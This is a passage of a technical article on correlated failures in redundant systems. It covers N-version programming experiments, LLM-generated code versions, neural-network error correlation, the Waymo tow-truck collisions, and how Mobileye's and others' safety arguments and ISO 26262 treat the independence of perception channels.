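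Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and three former students argued that the experiment's programming process had been casual, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, six versions had contained 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these faults was identical.

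In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that independence is a property of failures, not of faults. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and the Los Angeles study had published no failure rates that could be used to check this. The Los Angeles experiments that did report rates had produced much less reliable programs. A NASA-led study, whose researchers included one of the critics, had also rejected independence after examining 20 programs from four universities.

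The reply makes a convincing case that the failures were not independent. The critics may still be right that a better process would reduce the correlation, because no experiment at the time had compared processes on the same task. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one program they had studied, so their tenfold excess of joint failures can't be assumed to apply to other systems.

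One objection was about what counts as a failure. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a vote goes wrong only if a majority of versions produce similar wrong answers. He reasoned that if the wrong answers differ, there is no majority, which reveals the problem. For object detectors, such disagreement can reveal wrong classes and positions but not shared misses, because detectors that miss the same object don't disagree about it.

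### Programs written by AI models

AI models can now write many versions of a program cheaply, and two studies from 2026 used this to test again whether the versions fail independently. The studies are about code, not perception, but they show whether learned systems from different developers make different mistakes.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five coding tools, 23 underlying models and three programming languages into 69 configurations and generated one program with each. Of these programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of the 48 never failed on the million random inputs.

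The rest tended to fail on the same inputs. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both sometimes failed, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. To check this, a program needs the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger if the triangle they form has an obtuse angle. Others failed where the specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles near a threshold.

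Ron and colleagues then evaluated every possible vote of three programs. The average number of failures fell by two thirds, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, which they call strong evidence that the method is useful. But given the individual failure rates, groups of three would have averaged about 0.3 failures if the programs had failed independently, so correlation accounts for almost all of the remaining failures.

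Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied programs that 12 models wrote for 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three styles of prompt. They kept the programs that passed three basic tests. In 65.9 percent of pairs, the two programs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. On boundary cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 71.8 percent.

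A vote of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24 percent of that gain. Changing the model mattered more than changing the language, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. When the researchers inspected the code, they found that programs with different patterns of failure often contained the same underlying fault.

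Their calculation of how many joint failures to expect by chance treats all tests within a group as equally hard. Some of the excess therefore comes from the differences in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described, and would occur even among unrelated models. This doesn't change the value of a vote, because models that fail together outvote the correct answer whatever the cause.

Ron and colleagues list overlapping training data among the possible reasons models from different companies make the same mistakes. Perception networks could also share mistakes, for example if their developers start from the same published network or public driving dataset.

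### Measured correlations between neural networks

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021), Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic measured the correlation coefficient directly for neural networks that interpret images. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters (the EMNIST dataset) or to sort tiny photographs of animals and vehicles into ten classes (CIFAR-10), and varied whether the two networks shared training images, architecture and the method of setting their initial parameters.

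| What the two networks shared | Correlation, letters | Correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Training images, architecture and initialisation | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Training images only | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Architecture and initialisation only | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| None of the three | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Across all eight combinations, the correlation lay between 0.57 and 0.74. Using separate training images reduced it, while changing the architecture or initialisation made almost no difference. However, the architectures differed by only one layer. The letter networks that shared nothing were each wrong about 10 percent of the time. Their correlation of 0.58 means that when one was wrong, the other was also wrong about 62 percent of the time.

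Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images by how uncertain the networks were, to see whether shared difficulty explained the correlation. On the eighth of the images where the networks were most uncertain, the correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.45, depending on the dataset and on what the networks shared. On the images where they were most confident, it was close to 1. Confident errors are presumably rare, so that figure may rest on little data. Faulty labels are one possible cause of the high correlation, since a wrong label makes two correct networks appear wrong together.

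They then tried to make the networks differ by adding a penalty that pushes each network away from the other's wrong answers. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation for letters to about 0.5 and raised the combined pair's accuracy from 93.5 percent to almost 94.5 percent. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from more than 91 percent to about 72 percent. With five networks, a strong penalty reduced the average correlation from 0.70 to 0.43 but cut one network's accuracy to 39 percent. A network can avoid another's errors by making many errors of its own, so a low correlation is useful only if accuracy stays high.

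Giving each network a different view of the object worked better. The researchers rotated three-dimensional models of handwritten digits to five angles and trained one network on each view. The average correlation was about 0.24. Individual networks recognised between 70 and 82 percent of the digits, and at least one of the five was right for 97 percent. Adding the penalty for shared errors did not improve the results further. At a correlation of 0.25, two channels that each fail once in 1,000 inputs fail together once in 4,000, so the pair fails a quarter as often as a single channel.

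These are small image tasks, and the networks are far simpler and less accurate than a car's detectors. Gottschalk and colleagues note that their results do not apply directly to camera, lidar and radar, which differ from one another more than five views of a digit do. Engineers therefore cannot use 0.6 or 0.25 in a calculation for a vehicle, but they also cannot assume a value near zero. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing the value is near zero takes about as much test data as testing the whole system directly.

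Nagao and Machida's coverage and certainty figures allow a rough estimate of the correlation between the errors of full object detectors, though with simulated images from a single camera. By this estimate, two detectors were both wrong on about 9.6 percent of objects, and each was wrong on about 18.6 percent on average. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 3.4 percent, so the correlation is about 0.4. The errors include ghosts as well as misses, and ghosts that only one detector reports lower the correlation, so it is probably higher for misses alone.

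### The common causes

A common cause is a single condition that makes several channels fail at once. Common causes differ in when they arise and in what kind of diversity can reduce them.

| Common cause | Example | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Thick fog, or a pedestrian mostly hidden by a van | Sensors with different physics and positions |
| Training data | Neither network has seen an overturned lorry | Recordings from different places and fleets |
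| Labels | Annotators never mark people lying on the road | Separate annotation rules and teams |
| Architecture | Both networks shrink the image and lose small objects | Networks of different families |
| Specification | The list of object classes has no place for a vehicle under tow | Separately written requirements |
| Identical copies | Every car in a fleet runs the same release | Gradual releases and a rapid way to stop the fleet |

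The scene is the only cause in the table that arises on the road. Eckhardt and Lee's result means that the scene correlates errors even between channels that have nothing else in common. Developers can choose sensors with different weaknesses, but some scenes are hard for all of them. For example, a pedestrian mostly hidden behind a van produces few camera pixels and few lidar points.

The other causes enter during development. Training data had the largest measured effect in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments. Training on separate datasets lowered the correlation between failures but did not remove it, which suggests that the images or other shared choices account for much of the rest. Two datasets from one fleet of test cars may also differ less than two halves of a shuffled image collection appear to, because the cars drove the same roads and met the same kinds of vehicle.

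Labeling errors are a common cause that is especially hard to detect, because they can affect the test data as well as the training data. If annotators leave out people lying on the road, both networks learn to ignore them. If the same annotators label the test data, both networks are scored as correct when they miss these people, and the measured correlation excludes these joint errors. A similar problem arises if developers use a lidar detector to label images for the camera network. The camera network then learns to miss what the lidar detector missed, so two channels with different sensors have the same blind spot.

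Much of a learned component's specification consists of its training examples and list of classes. Knight and Leveson believed that an unclear specification did not cause the shared faults in their experiment, while Ron and colleagues traced some of the shared faults in their own experiment to an unclear specification. In a driving system, a gap in the list of classes affects the camera, lidar and radar channels alike if they all report objects in the same format. Channels can also share infrastructure, such as the calibration of the sensor positions.

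Copies of the same software are an extreme case, although in practice their inputs and internal states often differ slightly. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records of Tandem fault-tolerant computers, in which pairs of identical copies survived 82 percent of the failures that software caused, because many of these failures occurred only in states that the two copies did not share. In a test with Knight and Leveson's programs, researchers repeated a failed calculation with a slightly changed input, and it failed again between 0 and 99 percent of the time, depending on the fault. Copies can therefore mask errors that depend on small differences in timing or position, but not errors that persist despite such differences.

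### Two collisions with the same pickup truck

Two driverless Waymo cars made the same error within minutes of each other in 2023. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* 24E-013, filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes the first collision. On 11 December in Phoenix, a tow truck was driving straight ahead in a shared turning lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The pickup stuck out into the lane to the right, where a Waymo car came up from behind and hit it.

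A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup while the tow truck was still pulling it in the same way, according to The Drive's *Waymo AVs recalled after hitting same truck two separate times within minutes* (2024). Both Waymo cars were empty, the damage was minor and nobody was hurt. Waymo blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup, which led its software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly, according to the *Washington Examiner*'s *Self-driving taxi company recalls software after crashes in Phoenix*. The recall covered 444 units running the same software (NHTSA, 2024).

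Waymo described a prediction error, not a missed detection, so the pickup may have been in both cars' object lists. The case still illustrates a shared fault, because the two cars had separate sensors and computers and approached at different times, yet had the same outcome. A backup computer running the same software in either car would probably have made the same wrong prediction.

Identical software makes collisions come in clusters, because a scene that causes one car to fail is likely to do the same to the next car that meets it. It does not by itself raise the expected number of collisions per mile. The two collisions exposed the same software fault, so counting them as independent failures would overstate the number of separate faults. Identical software also means that one correction protects every car that receives it. The recall covered software older than a release of 20 December,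 nine days after the collisions, and Waymo updated its cars in late December and into 2024.

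## The argument that independent channels multiply to a very low failure rate

One of the best-known safety arguments for automated driving relies on multiplying the error rates of separate channels, even though correlated errors limit what a second channel adds. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) made this argument for Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted to show that a company can confirm an extremely low rate of sensing mistakes with a practical amount of recorded driving.

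### From one in a billion to 100,000 hours

The argument starts from a target of fewer than one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive this target by putting the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours and assuming that society will accept machines only if they are a thousand times safer.

Nobody can confirm such a rate by test driving. A car that has a fatal accident once in a billion hours on average still has a 37 percent chance of completing a billion hours without one. A test of that length with no fatal accidents therefore would not reliably distinguish it from a car that never has one. At 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, and any change to the driving software would require starting the test again. The problem is older than automated cars. Strigini and Fenton, who worked on software reliability at City University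 in London, wrote that it is impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before software is in operation.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose dividing the sensing into three subsystems that use different technologies and are developed separately. Each subsystem classifies the current situation as dangerous or not, and the system follows the majority. The system therefore makes a dangerous miss or ghost error only if at least two subsystems make the same mistake.

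The argument does not need perfect independence. It assumes that the errors $r_1$ and $r_2$ of any two subsystems satisfy

$$P(r_1 \text{ and } r_2) \leq c\,P(r_1)\,P(r_2)$$

for some constant $c$. If $c$ is 1, the two err together no more often than independent subsystems would, and if $c$ is 10, they may do so up to ten times as often. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most $p$, each of the three possible pairs does so with probability at most $cp^2$. The majority therefore misses it with probability at most $3cp^2$. The same holds for ghosts, so the probability of either mistake is at most $6cp^2$.

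The last step of the argument is that each subsystem needs only enough testing to confirm $p$. For a target of $10^{-9}$, the paper estimates that this takes about $10^5$ examples per subsystem.

### Hours, examples and half-seconds

The bound is correct, and the last step has the right order of magnitude. With $c = 1$, setting $6p^2 = 10^{-9}$ gives $p = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}$, or one mistake of each kind per 77,000 hours. But the objection to the direct test applies here too, because a subsystem that just fails this requirement would pass a 77,000-hour test 37 percent of the time. For 95 percent confidence, each subsystem has to drive about 230,000 hours without a mistake.

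The paper's introduction gives the amount as $10^5$ hours, but the later calculation measures it in examples. The difference is large, since 100,000 frames at ten frames a second last less than three hours.

The result of squaring $p$ also depends on the time span $p$ refers to. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, start from the same target and the same two-out-of-three vote, but calculate in half-second steps instead of one-hour steps. If errors are independent, each sensor may then make a dangerous mistake about once in 670 hours, and a test of roughly 1,000 hours is enough. Independent errors rarely fall into the same half-second, so the shorter step makes the requirement on each sensor about 85 times looser without any change to the sensors.

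The time step should be about as long as an error lasts. An unusual car can go unrecognised for a whole approach, and fog can last for hours. A half-second step treats such an error as a new, independent error every half second. The one-hour step in the 2017 paper is cautious for most errors.

The amount of testing needed depends only weakly on the target. German roads had 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres in 2019, which at 50 to 100 km/h is one in 2.5 to 5 million hours. A thousandfold improvement on that rate would require a target up to five times stricter. Because the bound depends on $p^2$, each subsystem would need only about twice as much testing, provided that $c$ stays close to 1.

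### How small c has to be

The correlation formula from the previous section gives $c$ directly. For two subsystems with the same error probability,

$$c \approx 1 + \frac{\rho}{p}$$

At $p = 10^{-5}$, a correlation of 0.01 makes $c$ about 1,000. The table shows the bound $6cp^2$ for three subsystems that each make one mistake of each kind in 100,000 hours.

| Correlation $\rho$ | $c$ | Bound on dangerous mistakes | Compared with the target |
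|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 1.7 billion hours | Meets it |
| 0.00001 | 2 | 1 in 830 million hours | 1.2 times too many |
| 0.0001 | 11 | 1 in 150 million hours | 7 times too many |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1 in 1.7 million hours | 600 times too many |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1 in 170,000 hours | 6,000 times too many |

The target requires $c$ to be no more than about 1.7, so when one subsystem errs, another may make the same mistake in at most one case in 60,000. Approximate independence is therefore an extremely strict condition at these error rates.

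Making the subsystems more reliable compensates for correlation only slowly. With $\rho = 0.01$, each subsystem would have to make no more than one mistake of each kind in 60 million hours, and confirming this would take about 180 million hours of testing per subsystem. That is one-seventeenth of the time needed to test the whole system directly, but hundreds of times more than would be needed if the subsystems were independent.

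A measured value of $c$ can also look harmless because the error rate is high. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) covers AI agents that triage cases, not driving. Two agents were each wrong in 19 to 20 percent of 82,332 cases, and both were wrong in 13.4 percent. Independent agents would both have been wrong in 3.8 percent, so $c$ was 3.53. At those error rates $c$ could not have been much above 5, because two agents cannot both be wrong more often than either one is wrong. The correlation between their errors was 0.61, which at $p = 10^{-5}$ would correspond to a $c$ of about 61,000.

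### Physical reasons for different failures

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use sensor physics to argue that $c$ is small. Bad weather impairs cameras but not radar, and irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but in different ways. The camera may miss an object, while the lidar may report a ghost because airborne particles reflect its pulses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count misses and ghosts separately, so these errors would not coincide.

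They also address bad weather that affects a sensor throughout a drive. If fog makes the lidar report dangers everywhere, the car slows down, and an unnecessary emergency stop from low speed does little harm. This is a sensible way to handle a common cause that the car can recognise.

The majority vote, however, requires every pair of subsystems to fail differently. The physical argument for this is good for camera and radar but weaker for camera and lidar, because fog also removes distant lidar returns and so can make both miss the same car. Radar and lidar can both miss stationary cars.

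Engineers can also learn little from physics about mistakes that come from training data, labels or specifications. Suppose they can explain 99 percent of each subsystem's mistakes by causes that do not affect the others, and the remaining 1 percent are shared. The correlation is then about 0.01, and the system makes up to 600 times as many mistakes as it would if the subsystems were independent. A list of different weaknesses, however convincing, cannot rule out shared causes down to one mistake in 60,000.

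### The version with two channels

Weast multiplies the failure rates of Mobileye's camera channel and its radar-lidar channel. If each has a critical sensing failure once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in 100 million hours, ten times better than the article's goal of once in 10 million. With a correlation of 0.01, they would fail together about once in a million hours, ten times worse than the goal.

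The article overstates how much driving a direct test would require. It equates 10 million hours at 30 mph with 30 billion miles, but the correct figure is 300 million, which a large robotaxi fleet can drive.

Mobileye makes the same claim on its website. In *True Redundancy*, it says validation takes "tens of thousands of hours" of data for separate channels and hundreds of millions of hours for a system that fuses its sensors early. On its safety methodology page, it argues that separating the sensors makes them more independent, in the sense that the system's probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' probabilities. Separation may well reduce the correlation between the channels' misses, but the product is correct only if that correlation is zero.

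### The reply in test frames

Gottschalk and colleagues, whose experiments found correlations of roughly 0.6 between image networks, also calculated how correlation affects the amount of test data needed. They started from German traffic in 2019, in which human drivers caused at most about one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. In their most favourable case, the car must be ten times safer than that, perception is allotted half of the remaining risk, and one labelled frame is needed every 10 metres.

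A direct test needs 1.5 trillion frames without a fatal error to reach 95 percent confidence. For two redundant channels, the paper assumes that the system fails only if both are wrong. The kilometres and the last two costs in the table follow from the paper's assumptions, including a labelling cost of about €0.78 per frame.

| Test | Frames | Driving | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system, directly | 1.5 trillion | 15 billion km | €1.16 trillion |
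| Two channels, correlation 0.01 | 36.9 billion | 370 million km | €29 billion |
| Two independent channels | 52.2 million | 520,000 km | €40 million |

The frame counts in the last two rows differ by a factor of about 700, which is the value of $c$ in the example from Gottschalk and colleagues, where each channel may fail about 1.4 times in 100,000 kilometres. Even so, two channels with a correlation of 0.01 need only a fortieth of the data that the direct test needs. Gottschalk and colleagues considered 36.9 billion frames hardly feasible, and under their least favourable assumptions the direct test needs 23,000 trillion.

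They acknowledge that some of these inputs are rough guesses. The time-step problem also recurs as a choice of distance. They square the failure probability per kilometre, and squaring it per frame would cut the requirement for independent channels to about a tenth. The comparison between rows is more reliable than any single number.

### Why a proof of independence takes as long as the direct test

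A team could try to measure the correlation and show that it is small enough. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much data this takes in the best case, when the true correlation is exactly zero. The team has to show that the correlation is no larger than the failure probability of a single channel. The number of observations is then

$$N \approx \frac{z^2}{p_{tol}}$$

where $p_{tol}$ is the failure probability that the whole system may have and $z^2$ is about 2.7 at their lowest level of confidence. The direct test needs $3.0/p_{tol}$, so measuring the correlation saves only a tenth.

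Suppose channel A errs once in 100,000 hours and a team claims that channel B shares only one in 10,000 of these errors, so that the pair fails once in a billion hours. To support the claim with 95 percent confidence, the team has to collect about 30,000 errors of A and find that B shares none of them. This takes about 3 billion hours, as long as testing the pair directly. The team can learn how often both channels fail together only by observing enough cases in which they could.

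The 2017 argument would require an even longer test. At $p = 10^{-5}$, each pair of subsystems may make a given kind of mistake together at most once in 6 billion hours. Confirming this separately for each pair takes about 18 billion hours without a joint mistake, six times as long as the direct test that the argument was meant to replace.

### What smaller claims cost

Defenders can make a weaker claim that doesn't require the channels to be nearly independent. If channel B shares none of 30 errors made by channel A, then with 95 percent confidence it shares fewer than about one in ten of A's errors, and the pair fails at most about a tenth as often as A alone. Showing a hundredfold improvement takes about 300 errors, again with none shared. These claims are modest compared with the result of multiplying the two failure rates, but a team can support them with evidence.

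*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) calculates the test effort for cases between independence and full correlation of sensor errors. It assumes three identical sensors under majority voting, 20 measurements a second, and a target of at most one dangerous perception error in 10 million hours. The table shows how long each sensor must be driven without an error to establish with 95 percent probability that the system meets the target. The figures for correlations of 0, 0.0001 and 1 come from the paper, and the others follow from the same model.

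| Correlation between sensors | Error-free test hours per sensor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 |
| 0.01 | about 570,000 |
| 0.1 | about 5 million |
| 0.6 | about 17 million |
| 1 | 19.2 million |

The 40-hour test allows each sensor one dangerous error every 20 hours. If the errors were independent, the vote would fail only once in 10 million hours. If the errors had a correlation of 0.1, it would fail about every 75 hours.

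Berk and colleagues found that a correlation of 0.00001 makes three very good sensors fail together 7.1 million times as often as independent ones. The comparison is correct but exaggerates the practical damage, because the system in that example still has 33,000 times fewer errors than a single sensor. With small correlations, multiplying the individual failure rates gives a far too low result, but redundancy remains useful. Berk and colleagues concluded that the problem becomes showing that the correlation is low.

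A team can shorten this demonstration only by collecting errors faster than ordinary driving produces them, for example by testing both channels in conditions where they often fail. Berk and colleagues describe measuring how rain, light and other conditions affect a sensor on a proving ground, then weighting the results by how common each condition is on the road. Engineers have to know and measure the important conditions beforehand, and the method can handle combinations of conditions only to a limited extent. The tests can show that both channels fail at once in fog, but they will miss a type of vehicle that neither channel recognises if nobody brought one to the test.

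Data from customers' cars could also supply examples of errors. Mobileye says it can draw on billions of miles from its driver assistance systems. This data is valuable for measuring the camera channel's errors, but it can be used to measure joint errors only if the same cars also recorded lidar and radar. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues noted in 2017 that few cars carried lidar.

### Estimating errors without knowing the truth

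Labelling is a separate obstacle. At one frame a second, 100,000 hours of driving contain 360 million frames, which would cost about €280 million to label at Gottschalk and colleagues' lowest rate. In *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019) asked whether engineers need reference labels. Their method estimates sensor error rates from how redundant sensors agree and disagree.

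The method covers a limited area around the car, which at any moment either contains an object or does not. Each sensor reports "object" or "no object", so three sensors produce eight possible patterns. If lidar and radar report an object and the camera does not, the camera has probably missed it. A statistical model treats the true state as unknown and estimates the miss and ghost rates that best explain how often each pattern occurs. It needs no labels, so a fleet could supply the data at little cost.

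Three sensors produce eight possible detection patterns, whose frequencies must add up to one, so the data provide seven independent numbers. A model that assumes the sensors err independently also has seven unknowns, namely how often an object is present, three miss rates and three ghost rates. The data can determine all seven unknowns, but no numbers are left to check whether the errors are independent. Five sensors give 31 numbers for 11 unknowns, which leaves room to estimate some forms of dependence.

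Adding sensors does not reveal a miss that all of them share, because the pattern of detections is then the same as on an empty road. The model can only estimate how often this happens from the observed errors, using an assumed form of dependence between sensors. In their 2018 overview, Berk and colleagues state that the method finds the correct error rates as long as the assumed form is adequate. They add that the dependence formula in their test calculations cannot represent certain extreme cases.

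In *Harnessing Disagreement*, 57.2 percent of the triage system's errors occurred while its two agents agreed. Among the dangerous errors, in which the system underestimated severity, the share was 90.6 percent. A monitor that flags disagreement would have missed most of the dangerous errors.

### Tests of these methods since 2019

*Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (Kryda, Berk and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on real data from five sensors with overlapping fields of view and compared the results with a reference based on high-resolution lidar and human labelling. The estimates had the right order of magnitude but did not match exactly. They are accurate enough to identify a sensor that performs badly, but they are a weak basis for multiplying failure rates, because if two rates are each wrong by a factor of three in the same direction,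 their product is wrong by a factor of nine.

Two years later, Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, applied the idea to the Waymo dataset. They obtained close estimates of the sensors' reliability, but the estimates were not robust to changes in the parameters. An engineer without labels cannot tell which parameters give the right answer.

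Berk, Schubert and colleagues were more hopeful in *Assessing the Safety of Environment Perception in Automated Driving Vehicles* (2020), concluding that requirements for individual sensors could "potentially" make validation feasible. Whether they can depends on the size of the correlation, and in their 2018 overview they had called for more research on it for cameras, radar and lidar.

Some safety calculations still multiply the channels' failure rates. In 2025, Werling and colleagues calculated that BMW's voting design would miss about one pedestrian in 90,000, assuming independent sensors. A correlation of 0.01 between each pair of sensors would raise this to about one in 15,000. The vote would still be far better than the best single sensor, but it would miss six times as many pedestrians as calculated.

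Direct testing has meanwhile become more practical for less demanding targets. Waymo's fleet had driven more than 200 million miles by August 2026, or about 6.7 million hours at 30 mph. If a given kind of mistake never occurred in that time, its rate is below about one in 2.2 million hours with 95 percent confidence. The 2017 target is 450 times stricter, and many software versions drove those miles. But this estimate doesn't require a value for $c$, because the cars drove with all their sensors working together.

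## How hazard analyses claim credit for masking

Few development teams write out an argument as explicit as Mobileye's. Teams usually claim credit for masking in routine documents, as a line in a worksheet, a gate in a diagram or a looser numerical requirement for a component. These documents show that someone expected the tracker or a second sensor to mask an error, but often not under which conditions.

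### Where masking enters the paperwork

A HAZOP, or hazard and operability analysis, comes from the chemical industry. A team of experts goes through the parts of a system and combines guide words such as "no", "more" or "late" with the task of each part to find possible deviations. For each deviation, the team records the hazard, the causes and the mitigation, meaning anything that makes the deviation rarer or its consequences milder. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, adapted the method to machines with learned components and tried it on an underwater robot that finds its dock by camera. These are three of their entries for the data flow from the camera to the classifier:

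| Deviation | Hazard | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | Erratic trajectory | No data from sensor (transient) | Acoustic guidance system |
| No action | Erratic trajectory | No data from sensor (transient) | Keep the maximum safe distance if uncertain |
| No action | Insufficient energy or power | No data from sensor (permanent) | Camera health monitor |

The acoustic system is a second sensor that can guide the robot while the camera delivers no data, so the first entry is a masking claim. The worksheet usefully separates a transient loss of data from a permanent one, but it has no column for the conditions in which the acoustic system works, or for evidence that it works in them.

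In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways a component can fail and trace the effect of each failure on the next stage and on the whole machine. If an object detector misses a car for one frame, its output lacks one box. An analyst who expects the tracker to bridge the gap will record the effect on the vehicle as "none". That entry can end the analysis of the failure mode, although it is true only for certain trackers, frame rates and gap lengths.

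A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as "vehicle does not brake for a stopped car", and branches down to its causes. Under an OR gate, any one cause can produce the event above it. Under an AND gate, all the causes must occur together, which is how a fault tree represents masking by a second channel. Analysts usually multiply the probabilities under an AND gate, which is correct only if the failures are independent.

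*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) models a perception system with two redundant sensors both as a fault tree and as a Bayesian network. The network includes the conditions that make each sensor fail, such as occlusion or dense traffic. A plain AND gate in a fault tree omits these conditions, so it underestimates how often both sensors miss together whenever the same condition impairs both.

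### A requirement 500 times looser

Masking credit can also loosen the requirement on the learned component itself. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, worked through a case from aviation, a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. Pilots are still expected to see the sign themselves, so the safety assessment allows the system to miss up to 2 signs in 10,000. A neural network examines 12 camera images in the time available, and the software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them. The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in at least 7 images. If each image is an independent trial with miss probability $p$, the probability of this is

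$$P(\text{sign not confirmed}) = \sum_{k=7}^{12} \binom{12}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{12-k}$$

For $p = 0.1$ this is 5 in 100,000, a quarter of what the assessment allows. Pai therefore lets the network miss the sign in up to 10 percent of images. Because of the confirmation rule, this per-image limit is 500 times looser than the assessment's limit of 2 in 10,000 per sign.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but argues that the formula only sets the requirement, that engineers have to verify it on realistic, dependent images, and that random misses are the tolerable worst case. The last point is wrong. A network that misses every image of one sign in ten, and never misses the other signs, meets the 10 percent limit, but the system fails on one sign in ten.

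To rule out such a network, engineers have to test the original requirement. Reaching 95 percent confidence takes about 15,000 approaches to different signs without a failure. Pai keeps that requirement on the list, so a team that verifies the whole list would find the problem, but it could miss the problem if it tested only the per-image rate, for which Pai calculates a minimum of 26,393 independent images.

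*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives a similar example for road vehicles. The detector has to find a stop sign in only 95 percent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, because later software receives many frames of each sign. A second requirement seems intended to allow a false stop sign in up to 1 percent of frames. At 30 frames a second, that is one every 3.3 seconds, which is acceptable only if later stages remove nearly all of them. Neither requirement limits how many frames in a row may be wrong, so a detector could meet the 95 percent figure and still miss one sign in 20 completely.

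### Hazard contribution modes

Smith and colleagues, a team that included Pai, had earlier proposed a way to list how a learned component can contribute to a hazard. They intended it for use alongside FMEA, because a learned component can be dangerous without failing. They sort hazardous outputs by whether the output is accurate and whether the developers saw such behaviour during validation:

| | Accurate output | Output with error |
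|---|---|---|
| Expected | A lane-keeping function follows a marking that road workers have removed | Sensor errors make a lane boundary seem farther away than it is |
| Unexpected | An aircraft banks left to avoid a collision, the best choice by its training, where the rules require a right turn | A detector with good average results misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background |

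An inaccurate output belongs to one of the four hazard contribution modes only if it crosses a safety threshold, which engineers derive from the safe limits of the whole system. The threshold can therefore include credit for masking before anyone mentions it. If engineers set the detector's threshold on the assumption that the tracker bridges eight missed frames, they have already claimed credit for the tracker when they classify a single missed frame as not hazardous.

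For outputs that cross the threshold, Smith and colleagues recommend mechanisms that reduce or mask the effect, such as monitors, fail-safe responses and diverse redundant implementations. Their draft template for the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough, requires the engineer to show that each output is either not hazardous or masked by the system once it exceeds the threshold. The masking option assumes that the system can detect the violation. That assumption suits a checker that rejects a dangerous path but fits a tracker poorly, because a tracker coasts whenever a detection is missing and cannot distinguish a missed car from one that has left the scene.

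Smith and colleagues expect these mechanisms to matter most for unexpected outputs, where engineers have the least data on whether masking works. They also leave interactions between components out of scope. Masking is such an interaction, so the template has a place for the evidence but no method for obtaining it.

### What the standards allow

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers faults in electronics and software. It ranks safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, and a higher level demands more rigorous development. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) sets the rules for splitting a requirement between redundant elements, called ASIL decomposition. Two elements built to ASIL B can together satisfy an ASIL D requirement. According to Werling and colleagues, the elements must be sufficiently independent,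 and each must meet the original requirement by itself. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that without sufficient independence, the redundant requirements keep the initial level. Part 9 also contains a clause on analysing dependent failures and an annex that helps engineers identify them.

ISO 26262 gives credit for masking by allowing less rigorous development of each element. This credit does not lower the estimated miss rate, because Part 9 states that it does not address nominal performance, such as how often a fault-free detector overlooks a car.

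The 2018 edition is still the published one, though a revision is under way. The comment period on a second working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* closed in March 2026, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* had reached the later stage of draft international standard by October. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL expected the new edition in 2027, with updates for artificial intelligence.

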